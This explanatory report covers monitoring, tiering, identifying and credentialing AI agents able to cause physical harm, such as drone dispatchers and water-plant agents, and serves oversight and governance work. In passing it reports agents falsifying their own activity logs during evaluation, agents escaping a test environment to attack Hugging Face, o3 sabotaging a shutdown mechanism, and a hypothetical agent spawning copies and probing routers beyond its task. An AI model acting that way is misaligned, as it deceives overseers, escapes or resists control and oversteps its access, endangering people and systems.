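# Real-time monitoring of AI agents that can cause physical harm: tracking, operator accountability and intervention

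## What monitoring a dangerous agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, through software or a machine, with limited human supervision. An agent asked to ship a parcel books the courier, while a chatbot only explains how to do it. The difference is a matter of degree. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider a system more agentic the more its behaviour aims at a goal, the less anyone has specified how to get there, the more directly it acts on the world and the longer it can keep going. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with tools, which are functions the model can call to read a file, send a message or turn a motor.

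Monitoring an agent means knowing that it is running and who runs it, following what it does, noticing when it becomes dangerous, stopping it in time, and working out afterwards who is accountable for any harm. An agent that drafts meeting notes hardly needs this, but an agent with destructive capability does, because restoring a backup can't undo physical harm. Destructive capability is the ability to injure people or damage property through the machines, systems or materials the agent can reach.

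### Two routes to physical harm

The most obvious way for an AI agent to cause physical harm is by directly commanding a machine. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, December 2026) describes using little more than a small Python module to connect Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, to a Ryze Tello, a small drone with a forward camera, a height sensor and no obstacle detection. Claude received the newest video frame for each decision and sent short text commands such as "takeoff" or "forward 50". The drone returned "ok" or "error" and reported its height, heading, battery level and temperature ten times a second.

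Machines under this kind of control are still a minority. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at about 5 million. Most deployed robots repeat a single task.

The other route is access. An agent with no body may have a login to the software that runs a plant, a laboratory's ordering account or a building's network. It can then open a valve by sending the same message a technician would send. How much harm it could do depends on what it is connected to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criticality of the connected systems (an energy grid matters more than a calendar), the channels through which the agent can reach them, and the permissions it has on them.

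Both routes depend on the agent's tools, which are changing quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that action tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, without seeing whether agents called the tools, and about two-thirds of the published tools were for software work, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents can hurt someone. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or browser, which is more worrying than the size of the rise. An agent with such tools can control anything a person can control from a browser, including a pump, if it has the password.

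### Who is who: a fleet of 200 drones

Suppose a firm delivers parcels with 200 drones, and a software agent dispatches them. The agent takes in orders, assigns each parcel to a drone, chooses routes and launch times, and reroutes drones when the wind picks up. Each drone has its own autopilot, which keeps it level and follows the route. The agent therefore doesn't control the rotors directly, but it can still send a drone into a crane. Two human supervisors work each shift.

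The hardware maker built the drones and their autopilots. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or the agent software. This case has two developers, an AI company that trained the model and runs it on its own servers, and a software house that built the dispatching program around it. The operator is the delivery firm, because it put the agent to work and can stop it. The users are the clerks who type instructions such as "clear the backlog by six". People under the flight path have no role in the system but may get hurt.

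This literature also uses the word "deployer", in two senses. For Chan and colleagues, it means the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, often the AI company itself. In the European Union's AI Act, it means anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which is close to the operator.

Each party sees a different part of the action. The AI company sees the text that goes in and out of its model but does not know where drone 117 is. The maker may receive telemetry, the data a machine sends while operating, but not the instruction that caused the flight. Only the firm could combine the text with the telemetry. Yet the firm's legal duties are fairly light, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them, with a stop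 function that brings the system to a safe state. It does not clearly require deployers, such as the firm, to implement the provider's oversight measures.

### The loop: identify, observe, detect, intervene, attribute

If a resident sees one of the drones hovering low over a schoolyard and nobody can identify it, the complaint never reaches anyone able to recall it. Remote ID partly solves this by requiring drones to broadcast their identity, their position and their control station's position by radio, but the agent that sent the drone broadcasts nothing. Operators also lose track of their own agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. The survey was run for a vendor of control tools, so the figure is best read as rough.

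If a firm can identify its dispatcher but not observe it, the firm knows that the dispatcher is on but not that it began routing over a motorway this morning. With observation but no detection, the motorway routes are in the data but nobody notices them. Either gap can produce a delay like the one that *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes at Meta in March 2026, when an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Without the means to intervene, supervisors can only watch an accident happen.

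The last step is attribution, which means finding what caused a failure and who is responsible. A firm that has grounded its fleet must decide what to repair before it flies again. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists the possible causes: the machine's perception, the model's reasoning, the settings of the safety checks, the controller, or the environment. Without structured records, the firm cannot tell these apart, and an injured bystander cannot tell whom to sue. With them, the five steps become a loop, because the firm can use what it learned to revoke the agent's credential (the digital proof that it may use a given system) or change what the monitor looks for.

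The steps also have to connect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) uses a comparable chain (authorization, execution, evidence, intervention, remedy) and proposes testing whether an outsider can follow a single action through all of it, or whether the action gets lost among separate logs, policy pages and support queues. Failures compound across the steps. If each of the first four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the firm would stop a dangerous flight only about two times in three.

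### Why timing decides everything

Even a complete loop is useless if it turns too slowly. Counting from the moment something goes wrong, an intervention helps only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm*

In a hypothetical case, a drone flying at 15 metres per second has left its route and will hit a crane 90 metres away in six seconds. The monitor needs two seconds of position reports to confirm the fault, and a supervisor needs another twenty to look at the screen and choose a response. The drone would hit the crane sixteen seconds before the supervisor decided. An automatic rule that decides in a tenth of a second and brakes the drone in three would bring the total, including detection, down to about five seconds, which is soon enough to prevent the collision. If the agent has instead picked the wrong landing site, eight minutes' flight away, the supervisor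 has enough time to respond. The same firm therefore needs both automatic and human responses, and it has to know in advance which faults require which response.

This problem is worse with a fleet than with a single drone. A bad weather feed could misroute every drone at once. Two supervisors who take twenty seconds over each alarm would need more than half an hour to get through 200 alarms, so someone must be able to issue one order to the whole fleet. Ordinary errors also add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

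*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents at all, because agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. This seems right if the monitor is a person watching a screen, but it is less convincing if the monitor is a program, though a program makes errors of its own.

The requirement is even stricter when harm is irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health or safety, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and someone must be able to confirm it beforehand or intervene while it is under way. Its examples are emails, payments and changes to live databases; a drone flying over a crowd is a clearer case. A firm that finds the pauses for confirmation too costly will be tempted to drop them. The paper proposes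 software that traces which planned actions depend on the one under review and lets the others proceed, so one doubtful flight would not hold up 199 good ones.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the current language of agent monitoring goes back to a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues. They wanted "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assessed three measures for getting it.

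An agent identifier is a label that shows an agent is involved in an interaction. More specific identifiers also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. The designer must choose which of the agent's outputs carry the label, who may read it and how specific it is. The label can come with an "agent card" that lists, for example, the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and past incidents. When the delivery firm's dispatcher requests a route from an airspace service, a label on the request would show the service whom to call.

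Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can flag or block it. Software would probably do most of the checking, because people could not keep up. Monitoring doesn't require a stored record. For example, a chat service can delete an abusive message as soon as a filter catches it and keep no copy of the conversation. A monitor can also check many agents together, which matters when each one's behaviour is harmless alone but the combination may not be.

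Activity logs are stored records of what an agent received and did. Investigators use them after an incident, and they can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for at the time.

The three measures cover identification, observation, detection and much of attribution in the five-step loop, but less of intervention. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledged that visibility is not sufficient by itself, and Chan added in a blog summary of the same title that people need working processes for acting on the information. The paper called for more research before the measures are adopted, partly because they could harm privacy.

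Since then, the definition of monitoring has expanded to include stopping the agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, defines its subject as automated monitoring that tracks behaviour, flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or calls a human. Identifiers and logs, which were options to explore in 2024, have become standard advice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes both as foundational and recommends a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging between developers, who build the recording system, and deployers, who protect the records from tampering and attach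 alerts to them.

Practice lags behind the advice. Another Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software frameworks used to build agents do not consistently produce the records that monitoring needs. *Who Can Say No?* reports actual tampering by agents, which falsified their own activity logs while under evaluation in July 2026.

### Limits instead of watching?

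A sceptic could object that monitoring is misdirected effort and that a sensible firm would make dangerous actions impossible beforehand. Srikumar and Nguyen address this objection. People who raise it usually recommend sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment) and hard limits on what the agent can do. The delivery firm could cap how high its drones fly, keep them out of a set area around every school, and block launches in high wind. Limits like these take effect immediately and collect no data about anybody, so the firm should set them wherever it can.

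They answer that monitoring is needed for failures nobody predicted, because limits only guard against failures someone foresaw. For example, a shop's promotion could bring in forty orders for one address, and the dispatcher could send forty drones to the same rooftop in the same minute, even if every flight stayed within the altitude ceiling and the boundaries. Testing before launch might not have revealed the problem either. Chan notes that new safety problems can emerge once users connect an agent to new tools.

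The answer is sound but slightly overstates the advantage of monitoring, because monitors also need some idea of what to look for. Chan and colleagues thought real-time monitoring best suited to breaches of clear rules, and Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a kill switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance. Monitoring's real advantage over limits is that its criteria can be vague. A hard ban on "unusual clusters of drones" would ground the fleet on every busy day, whereas an alarm for the same thing would only require a supervisor to take a quick look.

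Limits in turn make monitoring feasible, because they leave more time to intervene. At half the speed, the drone would take twelve seconds to reach the crane instead of six. An agent with few tools also gives its monitor fewer things to follow. The limits need monitoring too, because a boundary around a school won't protect it if the drone's positioning drifts by fifty metres.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* surveys runtime checks, which combine the two approaches. The agent proposes a physical action, and a separate system allows it, modifies it, blocks it or passes it to a human before anything moves. The review leaves open how to determine whether that system's picture of the world is reliable enough for the action in question. A check may approve a landing in a garden because the camera missed a child behind the hedge, and after that only continued monitoring during the descent can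 help.

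## Deciding which agents to track and how closely

An operator has to decide which of its agents to track and how closely to track each one, because most of them draft text or sort invoices and every alarm takes up somebody's time. A regulator faces the same decisions for a whole country, with less information. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets drive the choice in practice, which they compare to a hospital deciding which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

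### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the property that brings an agent under monitoring. The main candidates are the model's capability, the agent's access, the physical energy it controls and the sector it works in.

Capability is hard to measure directly, so lawmakers mostly use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a proxy. This identifies powerful models before anyone connects them to other systems, which matters because a model can help someone build a weapon without having access to any machine. It is also easy to administer, since few companies train such models. But the amount of computing used in training doesn't show which machines or systems a particular agent has access to.

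Suppose a weak model sends 200 commands a day to a valve at a chemical plant, and one command in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. It would send a dangerous command about every 50 days on average. A stronger model that errs once in a million commands would send one about every 14 years. Neither model could move the valve without access to it. If capability alone determined which agents were tracked, a strong model doing office work would be tracked and the weak one at the plant would be missed.

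An access trigger handles this case correctly, and it suits operators because they issue the logins. But operators often don't know everything a login permits. An account created for reading reports may also allow changes to settings. A capable agent might also get into systems that nobody meant it to reach, which is one reason to keep capability in the assessment.

Energy is the easiest of the four to measure. A heavy or fast machine can injure someone whatever software runs it, and a manufacturer can't easily disguise its weight. An energy trigger works badly for harm that doesn't come from a collision. An infusion pump can kill a patient by delivering a few millilitres of a drug with almost no force. The trigger also applies to one machine at a time, so a thousand light drones controlled by one agent could each stay below the limit.

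The sector trigger covers everything in a sector such as water supply or health care. It would require a hospital to monitor an agent that takes meeting notes as closely as its infusion pumps, so legislators usually narrow it. Under the EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within eight listed areas. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For water, gas and electricity supply, the list covers only safety components. An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity might therefore not count as high-risk, even though a bad schedule could leave a district without water.

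No single trigger is enough, but different triggers suit different parties. A government can count the companies that train very large models, but only the operator can find out which agent has the password to a valve. It therefore makes sense for governments to use capability to decide which developers to supervise, and for operators to use access to decide which agents to track. Energy and sector can then help determine how closely to track them.

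### Access that nobody granted

Warnings from US agencies suggest that operators should also count the systems an agent could reach without permission. In April 2026, several agencies warned of a campaign against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors, and linked it to groups associated with Iran. Digital Watch's *US agencies warn of cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure systems* describes the targets as controllers exposed to the internet. A software agent could reach such controllers too.

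U.S. agencies jointly warned that attackers had used AI-assisted tools to write programs that could interact with Siemens S7 controllers, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction.

The FBI warned more broadly on 5 December 2026 that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The sectors it named were government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes breaches and stolen data but does not mention anyone taking control of equipment. In an earlier advisory, the FBI described an automated hacking tool that attackers had used since August against targets in energy, health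 care, manufacturing and other sectors.

People are using AI to get closer to physical equipment, but none of these reports describes an agent that damaged a plant. If the office network connects to the controllers, an agent on it belongs in the inventory, even without a login to the control system. The reports weaken the common assumption that agents without that login can be left out.

### Where existing rules draw the line

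The best-known physical threshold is the weight limit for drone registration. In the United States, a hobbyist must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams (0.55 pounds). Drones that must be registered also need Remote ID, because a broadcast identity is of little use unless it can be looked up in a register. A business must register drones of any weight, so all 200 of the delivery firm's drones would need registration and Remote ID.

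The figure of 250 grams comes from an estimate of when a falling drone kills. A task force that the Federal Aviation Administration convened in 2015 assumed that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person whose head it hits. It then assumed a falling speed of 25 metres per second. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so

*½ × 0.25 kg × (25 m/s)² ≈ 78 joules*

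The task force estimated that drones of this weight would cause less than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours, given how often small drones fail and how many people are outdoors. European rules use the same thresholds of 250 grams and 80 joules, but also require registration for most lighter drones that carry a camera, because even a very light drone with a camera can invade privacy.

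Neither calculation depends on who or what is flying the drone. The Ryze Tello that Claude controlled weighs about 80 grams, so an American hobbyist could let an AI agent fly it without registering anything. That is probably fine for one Tello, but less clearly so for a large group of 240-gram drones flown by a single agent, because the task force estimated the risk from drones that fail separately.

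US lawmakers have instead focused on the model. Several bills and California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a 2025 bill sets the threshold high to cover frontier models and exclude routine commercial AI. The threshold will become less selective as more models exceed it. An analysis cited by JD Supra projects around 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

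The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but also considers company size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version applies its lightest duties to anyone who has trained a model above that threshold. Heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending. A regulator could raise these thresholds so that they reach the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* also limits the category to models with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks, so a specialised model that only steers cranes would fall outside it at any size.

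The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. It covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The two kinds of threshold diverge as computing prices change. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. If the price halves, the same training run costs about $69 million, so the Kill Switch Act would no longer cover the system, though the run would still exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

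A company must also meet three conditions to fall under the Kill Switch Act. It must operate such a system or something built on it, offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service or similar channel, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The delivery firm operates a system built on a large model but doesn't sell access to the model, so the bill would cover its AI supplier but not the firm. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

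This focus on developers is common. *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a federal draft from June 2026 leaves most deployers outside its direct scope. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regime for evaluating advanced models, which is a reasonable way to find a dangerous model but won't find one that has been connected unsafely to other systems. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act expressly left the regulation of deployers and users to the states.

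### The Partnership on AI criteria

Partnership on AI's 2025 report addresses how closely to monitor an agent in use, which the bills leave open. It focuses on agents at the upper levels (3 to 5) of an autonomy scale, which act on their own over many steps, so one error can lead to another. For these agents, the report bases the strength of monitoring on three factors.

The stakes are how serious a failure could be. The report's high-stakes examples include agents that affect someone's health or safety, work in a regulated high-risk field or can alter critical system operations. Summarising a document is low-stakes. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. A payment or a deletion counts as irreversible, and anything an agent does inside a test environment as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools and remembers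 earlier sessions has more of them than one that follows a fixed workflow. With more affordances, failures become subtler and more likely to cascade.

High stakes, irreversible actions and a wide range of possible actions each increase the need for reliable real-time controls. The report recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions, because each catches a different kind of failure. The check across a series matters for the delivery firm because each of forty flights to one rooftop would pass on its own.

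The examples come mostly from office software, and some of them are misleading for agents that control machinery. The report lists scheduling as a low-stakes task, but the drone dispatcher's schedule sends heavy objects over people's heads. An operator should therefore rate an agent by what its output causes, not by its task label. The criteria also omit how quickly harm can occur, which determines whether a human supervisor can intervene in time.

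In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) suggest another basis for tiers, the user's role, which ranges from directing the agent at every step to only observing it. They propose certificates stating an agent's level. The water plant could use a certificate to judge how likely a person is to notice an error. The level can't replace the stakes as a basis for tiers, because a calendar agent and a crane agent may have the same level.

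### Three deployments, three tiers

Suppose an operator uses three tiers. In the basic tier, each agent has an identifier and an activity log, which someone reviews periodically. In the live tier, a program also watches the agent continuously and a person can step in. The guarded tier also requires approval before any irreversible action outside set limits.

The first deployment is a warehouse robot that carries shelves. Loaded, it weighs 500 kilograms and moves at 1.5 metres per second, so its kinetic energy is about 560 joules. A 5-kilogram parcel drone flying at 15 metres per second has the same energy, which is seven times the figure used to set the drone weight limit. If tiers were based on energy alone, both would be in the same tier.

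The robot and the drones belong in different monitoring categories because the people near them are not equally protected. The robot works in a closed building among trained staff, and its laser scanner cuts the motors when someone steps into its path, whatever the software has commanded. The drones fly over strangers, and one bad instruction from the dispatcher can affect all 200.

At approval, the water plant's software agent has a credential that lets it read tank levels and draft work orders, which a technician checks and carries out. A bad draft could still mislead the technician, but the agent can't operate equipment itself, so the basic tier is enough.

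| Deployment | Worst plausible result | Tier | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Crushes a worker if the scanner fails | Basic | Log and fault reports; weekly review of near misses; immediate stop and alarm if the scanner fails |
| Dispatcher of 200 drones | Sends many drones into danger at once | Live | Continuous comparison of routes with positions; checks across flights; two supervisors, with one order that recalls the fleet |
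| Water-plant agent, read-only | Misleads a technician | Basic | Log; monthly test that the credential still cannot change settings |
| Water-plant agent, able to set pumps and chemical doses | Contaminates or cuts off a town's water | Guarded | Fixed limits in the controllers; separate water-quality sensors; a person approves larger changes; someone on duty at all hours |

These placements are judgements. If the warehouse admitted visitors, the robot would belong in the live tier, because visitors don't know how it moves. The dispatcher might need approval only for certain flights, such as those over a festival.

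### When access grows after approval

The last two rows of the table describe the same agent running the same model. Suppose the plant approved it in March to recommend pump speeds. In June an engineer gets tired of copying the recommendations into the control system by hand and gives the agent permission to enter them. In August someone adds chemical dosing. Each change saves an hour a day and looks minor, but together they turn the least watched deployment into the most dangerous one. If nobody repeats the assessment, the town's only protection is a monthly review of the agent's log.

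The law handles changes to a system after deployment poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The Act partly addresses the problem by placing the provider's duties on a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. But whether one extra permission changes the purpose is debatable, and an engineer who adds one is unlikely to consider the question.

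A more dependable solution is to tie the tier to the credential. The plant's access system would not give the agent permission to change settings until a new assessment was on record and the matching monitor was running. The same rule should apply when the agent gets a new tool, when the network gains a new machine or when the developer replaces the model, because each change makes the earlier assessment out of date. Fleets also need a size limit, so that a firm approved for 20 drones can't reach 200 by adding a few each month.

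The plant could also let the agent set pump speeds only within a narrow range and leave dosing to the technicians. That would avoid most of the cost of the guarded tier and save almost as much time.

### What civil schemes leave out, above all weapons

The agents with the greatest destructive capability are largely outside these schemes. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. US military aircraft don't need civil registration, so Remote ID doesn't apply to them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act names no military exemption, but an armed force that built a model for its own use wouldn't meet the bill's tests because it wouldn't sell the model. A commercial company that supplied a model to an armed force might still meet them.

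Part of this is justified, because a drone that broadcast its position and its pilot's position in a war would help the enemy attack both. But a military can still keep logs that only its own investigators read.

US policy has moved some way towards that. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, called for designs that let commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Outsiders cannot enforce these internal duties, and the directive did not cover unarmed platforms or cyber tools. It would therefore not apply to an unarmed supply drone or a military software agent with access to an enemy's power grid.

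No treaty in force requires a state to log what its autonomous weapons do, although the laws of war apply to them as to any other weapons and commanders remain responsible for unlawful attacks. Governments have for years discussed a treaty on such weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group was asked to draft elements of a possible instrument for the convention's 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Even if the group agreed on elements, they would bind only states that joined a treaty based on them.

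Sahoo (2026) proposes a "Control Quality Score", a single figure, updated in real time, that measures how much control people still have over a military agent. As control degrades, commanders would restore it or reduce what the agent may do. The score would fit a tiered scheme well, because an agent could move to a stricter tier during a mission instead of waiting for the next review. It is still only a proposal, and the score would be hardest to compute when an enemy is jamming the link that carries the data.

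## Identifying an agent and tying it to an operator

The water plant can tie an agent's permissions to its latest assessment only if its access system can identify the agent making a request and somebody at the plant is responsible for that agent. A car's number plate and a register identify the car and the person responsible for it. Software agents need a similar system, but it is harder to build.

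### Why software is harder to identify than a car

A car is a single physical object. The manufacturer stamps a serial number on it, the owner registers it, and a police officer who reads the plate can look up the owner. An AI agent has no physical body to carry a serial number, and the number of copies running can change within a day. The drone dispatcher might run as one copy at dawn and thirty at noon, and the firm might delete most of them by evening. The software house could also replace the underlying model one day and rewrite its instructions the next without changing the agent's name.

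*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem of identifying an agent with a story set in 2030. Someone asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-weight models to probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

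A real case in July 2026 involved far more agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. A follow-up investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

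Ordinary businesses also have trouble identifying agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities in companies outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes service accounts and access tokens as well as agents, so it doesn't show how many agents there are, but someone looking for them would have to sort through all of these identities.

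### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects an agent's action to the person or company behind it, much as banking rules require a bank to know its customer. It would connect the dispatcher's actions to the delivery firm, whether one copy was running or thirty. Thick identity establishes which agent acted, where "agent" means a unit that lasts over time and has coherent goals of its own.

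One argument for thick identity is that holding people liable may not be enough. The owner may be bankrupt, abroad or dead. Even a careful owner can't foresee or check every decision, since an agent that needed so much supervision would hardly be worth using. The law punishes a violent employee as well as a negligent employer. On this view, it should also be able to act on an agent directly, by taking away money or computing power that the agent needs for its goals. The penalty has to reach the right agent, because an agent has no reason to behave if another is always punished for what it does.

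It isn't obvious what should count as one agent. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt stated that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, in which case deleting one copy would be a weak penalty. The evidence is thin, because emphasising that a shutdown is final could change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

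Thin identity is enough for most purposes when agents can injure people. After a drone hits a crane, investigators need to find the firm that can ground the fleet and pay for the damage. They also need to know which copies share the fault, and they can identify those by version number and copy number. Neither task requires them to settle whether thirty copies are one agent.

### A company run by agents, or an object with an owner

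Arbel and colleagues propose solving both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

An AI manager would hold the company's private key, a secret number used to make digital signatures. An act would count as the company's only if it carried a signature made with that key or with a more limited token derived from it. The company couldn't escape responsibility by claiming that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. Anyone harmed could therefore trace the signature to the company and then to its owners, which provides thin identity.

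Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals risks losing the company's money, so it has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money for computing and disappear. Those that remain should behave as coherent units, without anyone having to decide in the abstract where one agent ends and another begins.

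Critics might object that this treats software as if it had desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that the scheme only requires agents to respond to incentives, whether or not they feel anything. A deceptive agent could use the company to build up resources, but they argue that it would otherwise do so out of sight, whereas courts can seize a registered company's assets. They also suggest taxes, licences and limits on size to prevent AI-run companies from coming to own much of the economy. These measures depend on governments still being strong enough to impose them, and part of the worry is that they might not be.

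The scheme looks weakest for physical harm. Arbel and colleagues say they will address the objection about catastrophic one-off harms but never answer it directly. They also favour limited liability for owners, so if an A-corp with $50,000 in assets poisoned a town's water, the victims could normally collect only that amount, unless a court held the owners personally liable for underfunding it. Competition weeds out bad companies by letting them fail, which is tolerable for travel bookings but not for chemical dosing.

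*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering the agent as a legal object instead of a legal person and tying it to one or more identified legal persons. Its definition of an agent expressly includes drones, vehicles and robots. Software would check the agent's actions in real time against machine-readable legal terms attached to its registration. The delivery firm would be directly accountable for its dispatcher, without a new company in between, so this approach better suits an operator that already exists.

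Either kind of register could also require a bond, which the operator would deposit before the agent starts work and which would be used to compensate anyone the agent harms. This would help most with an A-corp that has little money. The amount would be hard to set, because a bond large enough to cover a poisoned water supply would exclude nearly every operator.

### A working scheme, step by step

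A registrar first confirms that the delivery firm exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it, as a bank does before lending to a company. Without this check, a later signature would prove only that somebody unknown holds a key. The firm also names a manager who is accountable for the dispatcher and gives a telephone number that someone will answer whenever drones are flying.

The firm then registers the agent. The entry lists the agent's identifier (say, D-12), the operator, the software house, the model and its version, and the machines the agent can command. Each running copy gets its own number under that entry, from D-12/1 to D-12/30.

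Next, an issuer gives each copy a credential. The copy signs its requests with a private key, and anybody can use the matching public key to check those signatures but not to forge them. The credential contains the public key and a list of permissions, and the issuer signs it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The credential for D-12/7 might allow it to send routes to drones 101 to 150, inside the city, on behalf of the delivery firm, until 14:15.

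Every system the agent contacts checks the credential. When D-12/7 sends a route to drone 117, the flight-control server verifies both signatures, compares the route with the permissions and checks that the credential is still valid. It would reject a route for drone 160 because the permissions don't cover that drone. Arbel and colleagues expect a check against a national register to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. A drone at 15 metres per second covers at most 4.5 metres in that time, so the delay is acceptable for a new route but not for the autopilot's constant small corrections, which the scheme should not check.

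Finally, the issuer can revoke the credential by adding its number to a list that the other systems consult. This blocks new commands but doesn't land a drone that is already in the air. A system that has lost its connection can't see the list, so credentials should also expire quickly. If they last fifteen minutes, a thief could use a stolen one on a disconnected system for up to that long, and for seven and a half minutes on average. Thirty copies would then need 120 renewals an hour. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would raise that to 1,800, and an issuer outage of just over a minute would leave the dispatcher unable to send any drone a new route.

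A valid credential shows that the agent has permission, but the agent may still misbehave. If a malicious message hijacks D-12/7, the agent's signatures will still pass every check. A thief who copies the private key can pose as the agent, which is a reason to lock the key inside a hardware chip. Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. The checks on the operator therefore have to come first.

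### How authority passes from one agent to another, and where the trail ends

Agents often pass work to other agents. Suppose the dispatcher, D-12/7, asks a routing agent at the software house for routes, and the routing agent asks a third company's weather agent for wind forecasts. Each agent should hand over less authority than it has. The dispatcher may launch fifty drones, but it lets the routing agent only propose routes for them. The routing agent lets the weather agent see only the area and the time. If each credential includes the number of the credential it came from, an investigator can trace the chain from the weather agent back to the delivery firm.

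Such chains are uncommon. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that organisations rarely verify the links between agents cryptographically or explicitly assign responsibility for them.

Shared accounts are the simplest way to lose track of which agent or person acted. If all thirty copies and both supervisors log in as "dispatch-admin", the log shows that the account launched a flight but not which copy or person used it. The same thing happens when an agent works through an employee's browser, because the website identifies only the employee. This may become common as more agents get tools for operating a whole computer.

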